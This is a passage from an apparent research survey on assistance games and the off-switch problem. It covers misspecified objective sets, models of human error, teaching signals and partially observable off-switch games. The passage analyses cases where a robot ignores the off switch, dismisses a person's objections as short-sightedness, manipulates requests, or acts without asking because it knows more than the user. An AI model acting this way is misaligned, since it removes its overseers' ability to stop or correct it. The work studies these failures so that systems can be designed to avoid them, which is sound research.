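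Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few. The simulation supports this when the extra features are irrelevant. It doesn't cover a designer who doesn't know that fees or stairs matter and so can't include them.

### Checking whether the set is too small

Because no designer can be sure of having listed everything, Milli and colleagues also propose a test the robot can run on itself. The test relies on the fact that, when the size of the weights is capped, a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate and has seen only one order will follow that order whenever it is undominated.

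1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. It takes each of the ten separately, estimates θ as if that order were the first it had ever received, and checks whether it would have followed the order.
3. If the share it would have followed is clearly below one, some orders make no sense under any objective in the set. The robot concludes that features are missing and goes on obeying.
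4. If the share is close to one, it starts to act on its own estimate.

In the simulations, a robot with this test had a higher autonomy advantage than one without it when features were missing, and performed as well when none were missing. The test detects only orders that no objective the robot considers can explain. With ten actions and nine visible features, every order is undominated, so a robot passes the test even if it lacks one of the ten features. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, later constructed a counterexample to the test. The test also depends on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for a robot that uses its whole posterior.

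*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks for the same failure by estimating how well its set of objectives explains what a person does. In one case, a person pushes the robot's arm down because they want it to carry a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's objectives includes distance from the table. Assigning a probability to each objective can't reveal this, because the probabilities only compare objectives within the set. The robot therefore estimates both the person's objective and how noisy their behavior is. If the behavior looks nearly random under every objective, the set is probably too small.

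Under this method, the share-trading robot would notice that after ten orders to hold in a row, random choice explains the human's orders at least as well as any value of s does. This is because an order to hold has a likelihood of at most one third under every value of s, and exactly one third if the human chooses at random.

When none of the objectives the robot considers fits the human's behavior well, the robot can treat the poor fit as human error or as a gap in its set of objectives. If it treats the poor fit as human error, it will ignore the off switch, because calculations for the off-switch game show that a robot that believes its human chooses at random has no reason to defer. If it treats the poor fit as a gap, it can fall back on obedience, as in the test by Milli and colleagues. The data alone don't determine which reading is right, so the designer has to choose.

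Bobu and colleagues tried their method on demonstrations and, in a user study, on physical corrections to a robot arm, in both cases with few possible objectives. A richer set leaves out fewer objectives, but they expect it to make the missing ones harder to detect, because a large set will usually contain some wrong objective that fits the latest correction fairly well, and the robot will mistake the remaining mismatch for noise. Only a lot of varied input would expose the error.

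### Three ways to fill the set

The simplest way to choose the possible objectives is to write down a few features by hand. Most early assistance games were built this way. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten or fewer possible values of θ in earlier work, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A set that small is easy to compute with and inspect, but it is the most likely to leave out something the human cares about.

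A designer can instead choose a very broad set of possible objectives. Benavoli and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar options tend to have similar values. With suitable settings, it can come close to any continuous utility function. But these functions depend only on the description the robot receives, so if a hotel's description omits the stairs, none of them can take the stairs into account.

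A broader set of possible objectives also makes Rob depend more on his prior. Benavoli and colleagues note that preferences alone can reveal a utility function only up to changes that keep the order of the options, but the incentive to defer depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. If every loss in Rob's range of −10 to 90 were ten times as large, Alice would still give the same yes or no to every hotel, but the error rate at which Rob stops asking her would rise from 1.2% to 11%. Rob can't learn from her answers whether the losses are that large, so he has to rely on the prior or on another kind of evidence, such as her choices between gambles.

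Considering more objectives also takes more computation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which a human and an assistant play many rounds and the human's preference can change from one round to the next. With N possible preferences, Mᴴ actions for the human and Mᴬ for the assistant, there are (Mᴴ)^N × (Mᴬ)^(Mᴴ) pairs of strategies. For 20 preferences and four actions each, that is about 280 trillion. They found algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with N and whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

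These algorithms spare the designer from specifying a prior, the hardest input, but they learn from a reward that the assistant sees after every round. A robot deciding whether to leave its off switch alone sees no such reward. Polynomial growth in N also helps little when N is above 10⁴⁰⁰, as in AssistanceZero's Minecraft game.

The third way is to learn the distribution of goals from data, as AssistanceZero does. Laidlaw and colleagues took their goals from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that study participants built when asked to make any house they liked. They shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set of houses for testing. A neural network learned to predict the type of block at each location in the goal house from the human model's actions so far.

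A standard reinforcement-learning method failed in this game. While the assistant doesn't know the goal, most of the blocks it places are wrong and lose points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action, and searches ahead using its predictions. The results with the simulated human were:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
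|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

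Such a correction is the closest the study comes to testing deference, but it is a limited test. The player undid a mistake and the assistant inferred that the player was building a different house, but there was no off switch for the assistant to respect or resist. Laidlaw and colleagues warn of a related danger in one variant of the failed method, where they rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This could give it a reason to stop the human from acting so that it could place the blocks instead.

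The study also did not test goals from outside the set. The network trained only on houses, and the test goals were other houses from the same collection. It gives every type of block some probability at every location, so it does not strictly rule out any structure, but if a player wanted a maze, the assistant would be relying on probabilities learned without any data on mazes. The network also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty to counter this. In a smaller comparison, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% without the penalty, though the margins of error overlap.

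Ma, Qu, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the requirement of a fixed set of possible objectives. In their version, the human has several goals at once, and these can change during a conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and then add that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The results serve as rough probabilities. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, this method matched what users wanted better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly.

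A designer using this method doesn't have to think of dairy in advance, but the goal has no influence on what the assistant does until the language model proposes it or the user mentions it. That is much better than a permanent probability of zero, since a complaint can add a new goal to the list. But exact calculation is impossible over such an open-ended set, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that their method is optimal or that it converges. The off-switch theorem relies on the robot's probabilities being exact, so it doesn't automatically apply to this method.

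### When no single objective fits the person

All these methods assume that some objective describes the human. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption and calls it "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks all outcomes on one scale. If Berlin is right, no such ranking is correct, so there is no true utility function for the robot to find.

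This differs from indifference. Suppose Alice can stay at a hotel near her mother or one near her conference, and she can't say that either is better. If she were indifferent, a $5 discount on the first hotel would make her prefer it. If she still can't say which is better after the discount, no assignment of utilities fits her preferences, because if the hotels had equal utility and the discount improved the first, the discounted hotel would have a higher utility than the second.

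Berlin's view is influential but contested, so it isn't enough to support the objection on its own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that data on a person's choices can't reveal a preference where the person has none. If someone is forced to choose between the two hotels, the data look the same as if they had preferred the one they chose.

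An approximation may still be good enough for an off switch. If Alice can't enter the building, every reasonable weighting of her values makes the booking harmful, and it hardly matters which one the robot uses. The difficulty comes with options that are better in one way and worse in another, where forced choices can look like errors. Benavoli and colleagues model this by supposing that a person with two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, compares the options on

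wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂,

where the weight w varies a little from one occasion to the next.

Suppose option x beats option y by 4 on the first utility and loses by 5 on the second, and the person's weight w on the first utility averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person chooses x whenever w is above 5/9, which happens about 29% of the time. If x were better on both utilities, they would always choose it. A robot that assumes a single utility function will conclude that y is better by 0.5 and that the person chooses wrongly 29% of the time. If the robot is certain of that utility function and y is its own proposal, its incentive to defer is −0.29 × 0.5, or about −0.14. It therefore goes ahead without asking, even though the person has made no mistake.

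Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. In a demonstration, a simulated person with two hidden utilities made 100 choices and could keep more than one option each time. From these choices, their program recovered both utilities, up to changes that preserve the order of the options. The robot then prefers one move to another only if the first is better on every utility. They prove that, with this change, deferring to a person who makes no errors is never dominated, meaning that no other move is better on every utility.

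This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where an uncertain robot always does best by deferring to such a person. Suppose the robot proposes x and the person currently has y. Acting at once gains 4 on one utility and loses 5 on the other, while deferring leaves things as they are. Neither option is better on both utilities, so the robot has no reason to choose one over the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot is undecided and takes no action. The designer has to add that rule, since it doesn't follow from the human's utilities.

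Spizzirri makes a similar objection to all methods with several objectives. When the system has to act, it must weigh the objectives after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which Spizzirri says doesn't scale. The designer of an off switch wants the system to ask, so the objection is weaker here than against a system meant to run unsupervised. It still has some force, because someone has to decide what happens when the human can't choose. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better in every respect, which favours leaving things as they are even when that has bad results.

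## Modelling how people's behaviour reflects what they want

Even when the robot's set of possible objectives includes the right one, the robot can identify it only through a human model, which gives the probability of each human action under each objective. For example, a human with an off switch has only two actions, but the robot can interpret either one in opposite ways, depending on its human model.

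### One command, three meanings

Suppose Rob thinks there is a 70% chance that a booking is worth 10 to Alice and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. He proposes it, and she presses "stop".

| What Rob assumes about Alice | Chance, after "stop", that the booking is harmful | Expected value of booking anyway | Incentive to defer, before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops 95% of harmful bookings and 5% of good ones | 89% | −7.8 | 2.5 |
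| She presses "stop" half the time, whatever the booking is worth | 30% | 4 | −2 |
| She stops 5% of harmful bookings and 95% of good ones | 2% | 9.6 | −6.5 |

The top row describes an attentive user, and the middle row could describe a toddler using Alice's phone. In the bottom row, Rob believes that a software update has swapped the labels on the two buttons, so that Alice presses "stop" when she wants the hotel.

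Rob starts from the same prior in every row and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Any of the three assumptions could be true. If the labels really are swapped, Rob serves Alice well by taking "stop" as a yes. If they aren't, taking it that way means her objection makes him more confident in the booking, and a second press would increase his confidence further.

### The wrong amount of noise

Rob makes a milder mistake if he correctly assumes that Alice is noisily rational but uses the wrong β. Suppose he assigns a 90% probability to an offer being worth 2 to Alice and a 10% probability to it being worth −2. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the offer is bad by exp(2/β). If Rob assumes β = 1, he gives up on the offer after two refusals. If he assumes β = 4, he needs five, and with β = 10 he needs eleven. So if Alice's true β is 1 and Rob assumes 4, he gives up three refusals later than he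 should.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't have this problem. Under noisy rationality, choice probabilities depend only on the ratio θ/β, so the human's orders give evidence only about that ratio. A robot that assumes four times the true β gets an estimate of θ four times as large as it would with the true β. Multiplying every weight by four doesn't change which action scores highest, so the robot acts the same way. For example, if Alice has refused an offer three times and accepted it once, the estimate of its value is −β ln 3. That is −1.1 with β = 1 and −4.4 with β = 4. Both are negative, so Rob drops the offer in either case.

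The Bayes-optimal robot can't rescale like this, because its prior is about the actual size of θ. The noise level β determines how much weight the orders get relative to that prior. As β approaches 0, the orders outweigh the prior, and as β grows, the robot stays closer to the prior. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the cruder estimate to the nominally optimal one.

That advice has a drawback for an off switch, though. The maximum-likelihood robot is immune to a wrong β because it has no prior and keeps a single estimate, but a robot that treats a single estimate as the truth never gains by deferring. This matters less for the robot Milli and colleagues study, which hears every order before deciding whether to follow it. The robot also loses its immunity if it compares its estimate with a cost it knows from elsewhere. If Alice had accepted three times and refused once,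 Rob would value the offer at 1.1 with β = 1 and 4.4 with β = 4. With a fee of 3, Rob would drop the offer in the first case and go ahead in the second.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A noisily rational person is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one, however large β is. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as overweighting the near future, being too optimistic, and fearing losses more than they value equal gains.

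*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid world, a map of squares with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, since otherwise the person would have gone up. In simulations on randomly generated problems and on a driving task, assuming noisy rationality harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. When the robot knew which bias the person had, the bias sometimes improved its inferences.

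Modelling people's biases can help a robot learn what they want, but it can also give the robot grounds to overrule them. Suppose Alice halts a renovation on its first noisy day. A robot that assumes noisy rationality takes this as evidence that she doesn't want the renovation. A robot that assumes she is short-sighted treats the halt as a reaction to the noise and learns little about whether she wants the finished kitchen. The second robot serves her better if she is in fact short-sighted. But if she has changed her mind about the kitchen, the second robot can dismiss each of her objections as short-sightedness.

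### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't separate people's biases from their objectives by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that represents everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

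Any reward function at all fits any behaviour, because some planner produces π whatever R is. Three simple pairs show the range:

- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R gives 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else.
- The person would behave this way whatever they wanted, and R is zero everywhere.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and R gives −1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else.

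These match the attentive user, the toddler and the swapped labels. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot predicts the person perfectly. Whatever policy the robot adopts, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a long program. The three pairs above need programs hardly longer than one that describes the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest. Any realistic pair (p, R) also has a reversed pair, in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards, and the reversed pair needs only a slightly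 longer program. This part of the argument holds for programming languages that can express operations such as "take the negative" briefly, but not for every language, since one could invent a language that gives the realistic pair a very short name.

In the off-switch example, suppose Rob gives a probability q to the labels being swapped and otherwise assumes Alice is attentive. With the numbers in the table, his incentive to defer is 2.5 − 9q, so he asks her only if q is below 28%. At q = 50%, her answer carries no information. A robot that weighed explanations by simplicity alone would give similar weights to an account of Alice and its reversal, so its q would be close to 50%.

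Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer has to add "normative assumptions", which are claims about people's goals or reasoning that no observation could establish. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people often agree when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share such assumptions.

The more the designer has to assume, the more serious this problem is. A robot that learns to run a household only by observing people needs a fairly complete model of human error. An off switch requires only the assumption that Alice stops harmful actions more often than good ones, by a large enough margin given how confident the robot is. Few people would dispute this assumption for an ordinary adult with a working button, but it is more open to dispute when a plan's harms come before its benefits, or when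 the robot has information that Alice lacks.

### How nearly right the model must be

No designer will get the human model exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right objective. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both discouraging and encouraging results on this question. It measures the gap between the real person and the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probability for each action matches the person's, and grows as the person more often takes actions to which the model assigns a low probability.

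Their discouraging result concerns problems with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any set of observations and any gap, however small, they can construct a person whose behaviour stays within that gap of the robot's model everywhere, but whose true objective is far from the robot's estimate. Each observed action is also the one this person was most likely to take. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour almost only at the actions the robot happened to observe. For example, a steering angle of 10° might be likely and one of 10.1° very unlikely.

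The encouraging result rules out such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward everywhere as a function of the objective's parameters, at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, so improving the model always lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also found that small divergences didn't produce large errors in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, both with simulated biases and with data from real players.

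However, the limit on the squared error is loose when c is small. For a yes-or-no decision under noisy rationality with β = 1, c is π(1 − π) at the most extreme value the robot considers, where π is again the chance of approval. If values run from −5 to 5, c is about 0.0066, and the limit is about 300 times the divergence. A divergence of 0.01 then allows a typical error of 1.7 on that scale. When the stakes are high, the robot learns little from Alice's answers about how large a value is, because she gives nearly the same answer to everything that is clearly good.

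Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the human model are harmless given unlimited data. By the weaker of their two standards, an error is harmless if the learned objective has the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The stronger standard requires the two objectives to rank all policies in the same order.

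| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance and the best actions stay the most likely | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus, and nothing else |

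Noisy rationality does well on the weaker standard, but deference requires more. Suppose Alice accepts a luxury hotel worth 10 to her only 60% of the time, because big bills make her nervous, and accepts a plain hotel worth 2 to her 90% of the time. With β = 1, Rob infers that the luxury hotel is worth 0.4 to her and the plain one 2.2. He is right that she would like either hotel, but he ranks them in the wrong order and misjudges how much each is worth to her, and the incentive to defer depends on those amounts.

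The finding that a wrong β is harmless agrees with Milli and colleagues' results and has a similar limitation. With unlimited data, the prior no longer matters, but a robot interpreting its first "stop" has almost no data, so a wrong β can still mislead it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much less the person values a reward for being later, or to a wrong belief about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how bad the resulting errors can be, using a distance between the learned and true objectives. The distance runs from 0, when the two objectives rank all policies alike, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

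Suppose Alice values a reward tomorrow at 0.99 of the same reward today, but the robot assumes 0.98. Consider an objective that gives 980 for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it the next day. The robot calculates that the reward and penalty cancel, since 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. It therefore expects Alice to behave the same way whether or not her objective includes them, so it can't rule them out by watching her. To Alice, a visit to the room would be worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If the reward and penalty were both a thousand times larger, a visit would be worth −10,000, which could outweigh everything else in the objective.

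Hardly anyone has an objective like that, so a designer could exclude such pairs from the hypothesis set. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the true objective must remain in the set. Restricting the set conflicts with the case for a broad one, but a broad set contains more objectives that the robot can confuse with the true one if its human model is slightly wrong.

They also prove that, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the objective, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the learned ranking almost the reverse of the true one. If Alice only slightly prefers one hotel to another, her choices are nearly random and hard to distinguish from those of someone with the opposite slight preference. A robot that reverses her preference in this case does little harm, but their scale ignores how strong preferences are and so counts the mistake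 in full.

Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly because of that choice of scale. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, which puts two weak, opposite preferences close together. It also puts an objective far from a copy of itself multiplied by 100, although both lead to the same actions. Skalse and Abate also object that the assumption behind the encouraging result is hard to interpret and that nobody has established how often it holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. So the theorems do not guarantee in general that a nearly right human model is good enough, though the experiments suggest that ordinary biases often do less damage than the worst cases.

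### Options the person didn't have

Every model of human behaviour also contains an assumption about what the person could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly wrapped packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

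Freedman and colleagues tested which mistakes matter by simulating people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and giving the robot a wrong list of the routes each person had been choosing from. The mistake usually made no difference to what the robot then did. The results were worst when the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person's list also had routes missing from the robot's. In the extreme case, the demonstrated route was the worst on the robot's list for the person's true objective, so the robot's estimate of that objective shifted towards the opposite one.

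In one version, based on a realistic misunderstanding, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among others. The best route avoided the lava and didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected the best route, so it learned a badly wrong objective.

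Some mistakes cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's, with the other being the robot's. Designers can't count on this, because they may consistently overestimate what people notice, and those mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

With an off switch, the most common mistake of this kind may be treating silence as consent. Suppose Rob has the same 70% prior as before and books unless Alice presses "stop" within an hour. If he assumes that she saw the message and is attentive, her silence lowers his estimate of the chance that the booking is harmful from 30% to 2%. But if her phone was off, she couldn't have pressed "stop", and the chance is still 30%. In the lava grids, robots that assumed people had more options than they did usually ended up less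 certain than they should have been. Here the same mistake makes Rob overconfident, so a designer can't assume that it will make a robot more cautious.

People can also have an option and be unable to judge it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model users who review an assistant's proposals, such as changes to a program. The further a proposal departs from the current version, the harder it is to check. In their model, the chance of acceptance is

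1 / (1 + exp(−κ[V − ρg(d)])),

where V is the gain in value to the user, d is the distance from the current version, g turns distance into difficulty, ρ is how much difficulty puts this user off, and κ is how decisively they respond. With κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², a proposal worth 3 at a distance of 3 has an 18% chance of acceptance. An assistant that ignored the difficulty would infer from that rate that the proposal was worth −1.5.

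Zhu and colleagues prove that the assistant learns most about ρ from proposals that the user will probably reject. In their example, where value grows in proportion to distance, the most informative proposal has about a 17% chance of acceptance. Their planner, which takes this into account, did better in simulations than planners that ignored difficulty or didn't look ahead, at least where difficulty was the main obstacle.

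In that setting a rejection always takes effect, so an assistant that thinks the user rejected something good can only propose something else. If the assistant could bypass the user, the same model would give it a reason to do so. It could attribute a veto of any ambitious plan to the effort of understanding the plan, and the more ambitious the plan, the weaker the veto would be as evidence against it.

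### People who act in order to teach

So far the person has acted only to get what they want, but someone who knows a robot is watching may choose actions to convey information to it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building game in which a side move can raise a literal robot's probability for shape A by only a limited amount. If the robot's prior b on A is below one third, it builds shape B whichever move the human makes, and they call it incorrigible in the short term.

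Assuming a more rational human doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the true goal has k equally good first moves and the rival goal has m, including all k of the others. A perfectly rational person who isn't trying to teach picks evenly among the good moves. After seeing a move that suits both goals, the robot's probability for the true goal is

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)),

which exceeds one half only if b is above k/(k + m). In the block game k is 1 and m is 2, which gives one third. If both goals have the same good moves, the robot learns nothing and keeps its prior.

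The robot that escapes the limit models the human as a teacher who predicts how a literal, slightly random robot would respond to each move and chooses accordingly. If b = 1/4 and the imagined robot has a noise level of 1, someone who wants B can expect a payoff of 1.76 from a top move and 1.20 from a side move, so they choose the top. Someone who wants A can expect −0.24 from the top and 0.80 from the side, so they choose the side. The robot can now infer the person's goal from their move.

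This is demanding for the human, who needs to know the robot's prior and act on a difference of 0.56 that exists only because the imagined robot is slightly random. A perfectly decisive literal robot would build B after either move, so the human would have no reason to prefer one. The human also needs to choose precisely. If the human teaching the robot is noisily rational with β = 0.2, a side move raises the robot's probability for A from 25% to 86%. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 40%, no higher than the literal robot's limit, and the robot builds B.

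Lazarski and Fernández Fisac don't expect people to do these calculations. They compare the code to meeting at noon when nobody has named a time, a convention people can reach by shared intuition. Their guarantee covers games in which signalling carries no penalty for the human. They checked it computationally, without human participants.

They also mention an earlier worry in the alignment literature, that a robot which expects teaching may be more sensitive to errors in its human model, in particular about whether the person means to teach. The block game is small enough to test this. If one person in four wants A, so that the robot's prior is correct, the average payoffs are:

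| | Human acts literally | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot interprets literally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot expects teaching | 1.25 | 2 |

The worry is justified here, because the robot that expects teaching does worse when people don't teach. Half of those who want B then place a block at the side and get A. The robot does better only if more than a third of people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if its model is inaccurate, a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That is true in one sense, but a person who doesn't know the code controls the outcome without meaning to. A better argument for their robot is that it can do better when the prior is wrong. If half of people want A but the robot's prior probability for A is one quarter, the literal robot averages 1, while the robot that expects teaching averages 1.5 even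 when nobody teaches. Their robot depends less on a correct prior over objectives and more on a correct human model, so which robot is safer depends on which of the two the designer is more likely to get wrong.

### When the robot can change what people say

A human model also predicts how people respond to the robot's own behaviour, including attempts to influence them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a case where a robot that maximises the human's payoff does harm because it is wrong about how people respond. A person wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each equally likely. The robot first decides whether to manipulate the person, then hears which option they ask for, then picks one. Without manipulation, people ask for what they want. With manipulation, someone who wants 0 asks for 1, someone who wants 1 asks for 2, and someone who wants 2 asks for 0.

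The robot also considers a second kind of person, whose request shifts the other way. (Carey and Everitt describe this person as always reporting accurately, but the policy they give as optimal fits only a shift in the opposite direction.) A robot that knows which kind of person it faces can undo the shift and pick the right option.

| Robot's policy | Payoff if requests shift up | Payoff if requests shift down |
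|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then undo an upward shift | Above 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulate, then undo a downward shift | −2/3 | Above 2/3 |
| Don't manipulate, and obey | 2/3 | 2/3 |

According to Carey and Everitt, the robot manipulates the human regardless of which kind of person it thinks is more likely, and its prior over the two human models determines only how it decodes the request. If the prior favours the wrong model, the human ends up worse off than with no robot. Switching off is worth 0, and obeying would have been worth 2/3 in both cases.

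The payoffs suggest that the prior also determines whether the robot manipulates at all. Suppose manipulation with correct decoding is worth 0.1 more than obeying. The robot then gains by manipulating only if it is more than 93% sure which way requests shift. At even odds, the robot does better to leave the person alone and obey. Uncertainty about the human model can therefore protect people as uncertainty about the objective does, but misplaced confidence removes this protection.

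The robot's prior over objectives is correct throughout this example, since each option is equally likely to be the one the person wants. People's requests can't reveal the mistake, because whichever way manipulation shifts them, the robot hears 0, 1 and 2 equally often. It could manipulate a thousand people and give every one of them the wrong option without finding any evidence against its model in their requests.

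## Allowing for private information, repeated decisions and costly questions

Besides a correct prior and a rational human, the off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, that the robot makes a single proposal, and that the robot loses nothing by asking. Changing any of the last three assumptions can give the robot good reason not to defer, even if the first two hold.

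### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

A capable robot may have read files or taken measurements that its user never sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines how deference changes when each player sees only part of the situation. The robot and the human each get an observation that depends on the true state of the world. As in the original game, the robot then acts, waits for the human or switches itself off, and both receive the same payoff. Both know the rules, the payoffs and the probability of each state, and the human decides rationally based on their own observation.

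In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The robot has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
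|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, whereas legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the robot always waits for the user's decision, the user learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user says no. On version 2.0, saying yes is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the user says yes. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

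If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, and the user answers as before, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. Two players who shared all their information could earn at most 2.

The robot does better by not asking about legacy code because the user's answers would be wrong. The user would refuse legacy code that works on version 1.0 and approve code that fails on version 2.0. The user is perfectly rational, but their answers about legacy code are as misleading as if the labels on their "stop" and "go" buttons had been swapped.

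This is still a failure to defer, because the robot does something the user had no chance to stop, and half the time it turns out badly. If the payoffs capture everything the user cares about, the user has little to complain about, since they do better on average. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may be only the closest match to what the user acts to maximise, and may omit some of what the user wants.

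The same example shows how much harm such an omission could do. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files, a loss of 20. The user knows this, but the robot's table still lists −1. The robot's policy now averages (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3, even if the user realises that a question always means modern code. If the robot had always waited, the user would have refused on both versions, for an average of 0.

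### Who should make the decision

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the state. If the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole state. In the original off-switch game, the robot's observations are redundant, which is why it can always defer to a rational human.

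Communication can make a player's observations redundant. In the file-deletion game, the robot could say whether the code is legacy or modern when it asks. The user would then always answer correctly, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Alternatively, the user could tell the robot which version they have, and the robot could decide alone, which would also give an average of 2. A designer comparing only payoffs would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, but the off switch stays in use only if the robot reports what it knows.

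Between these extremes, one might expect a better-informed human to get more deference. A variant of the game with three equally likely versions shows that this can fail:

| User's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. Their best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse otherwise. With type A code, waiting gives an average payoff of 3/3 = 1, while acting at once gives (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3. Waiting is also better with type B code, so the robot always waits, and the overall average payoff is 1.

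Suppose the user can now see the full version number. They can approve on 1.1 and refuse on 1.0, which is correct for type B code and raises the value of waiting from 1 to 2. The same answers are wrong for type A code, where waiting is now worth only (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3. So the robot runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the robot asks half as often.

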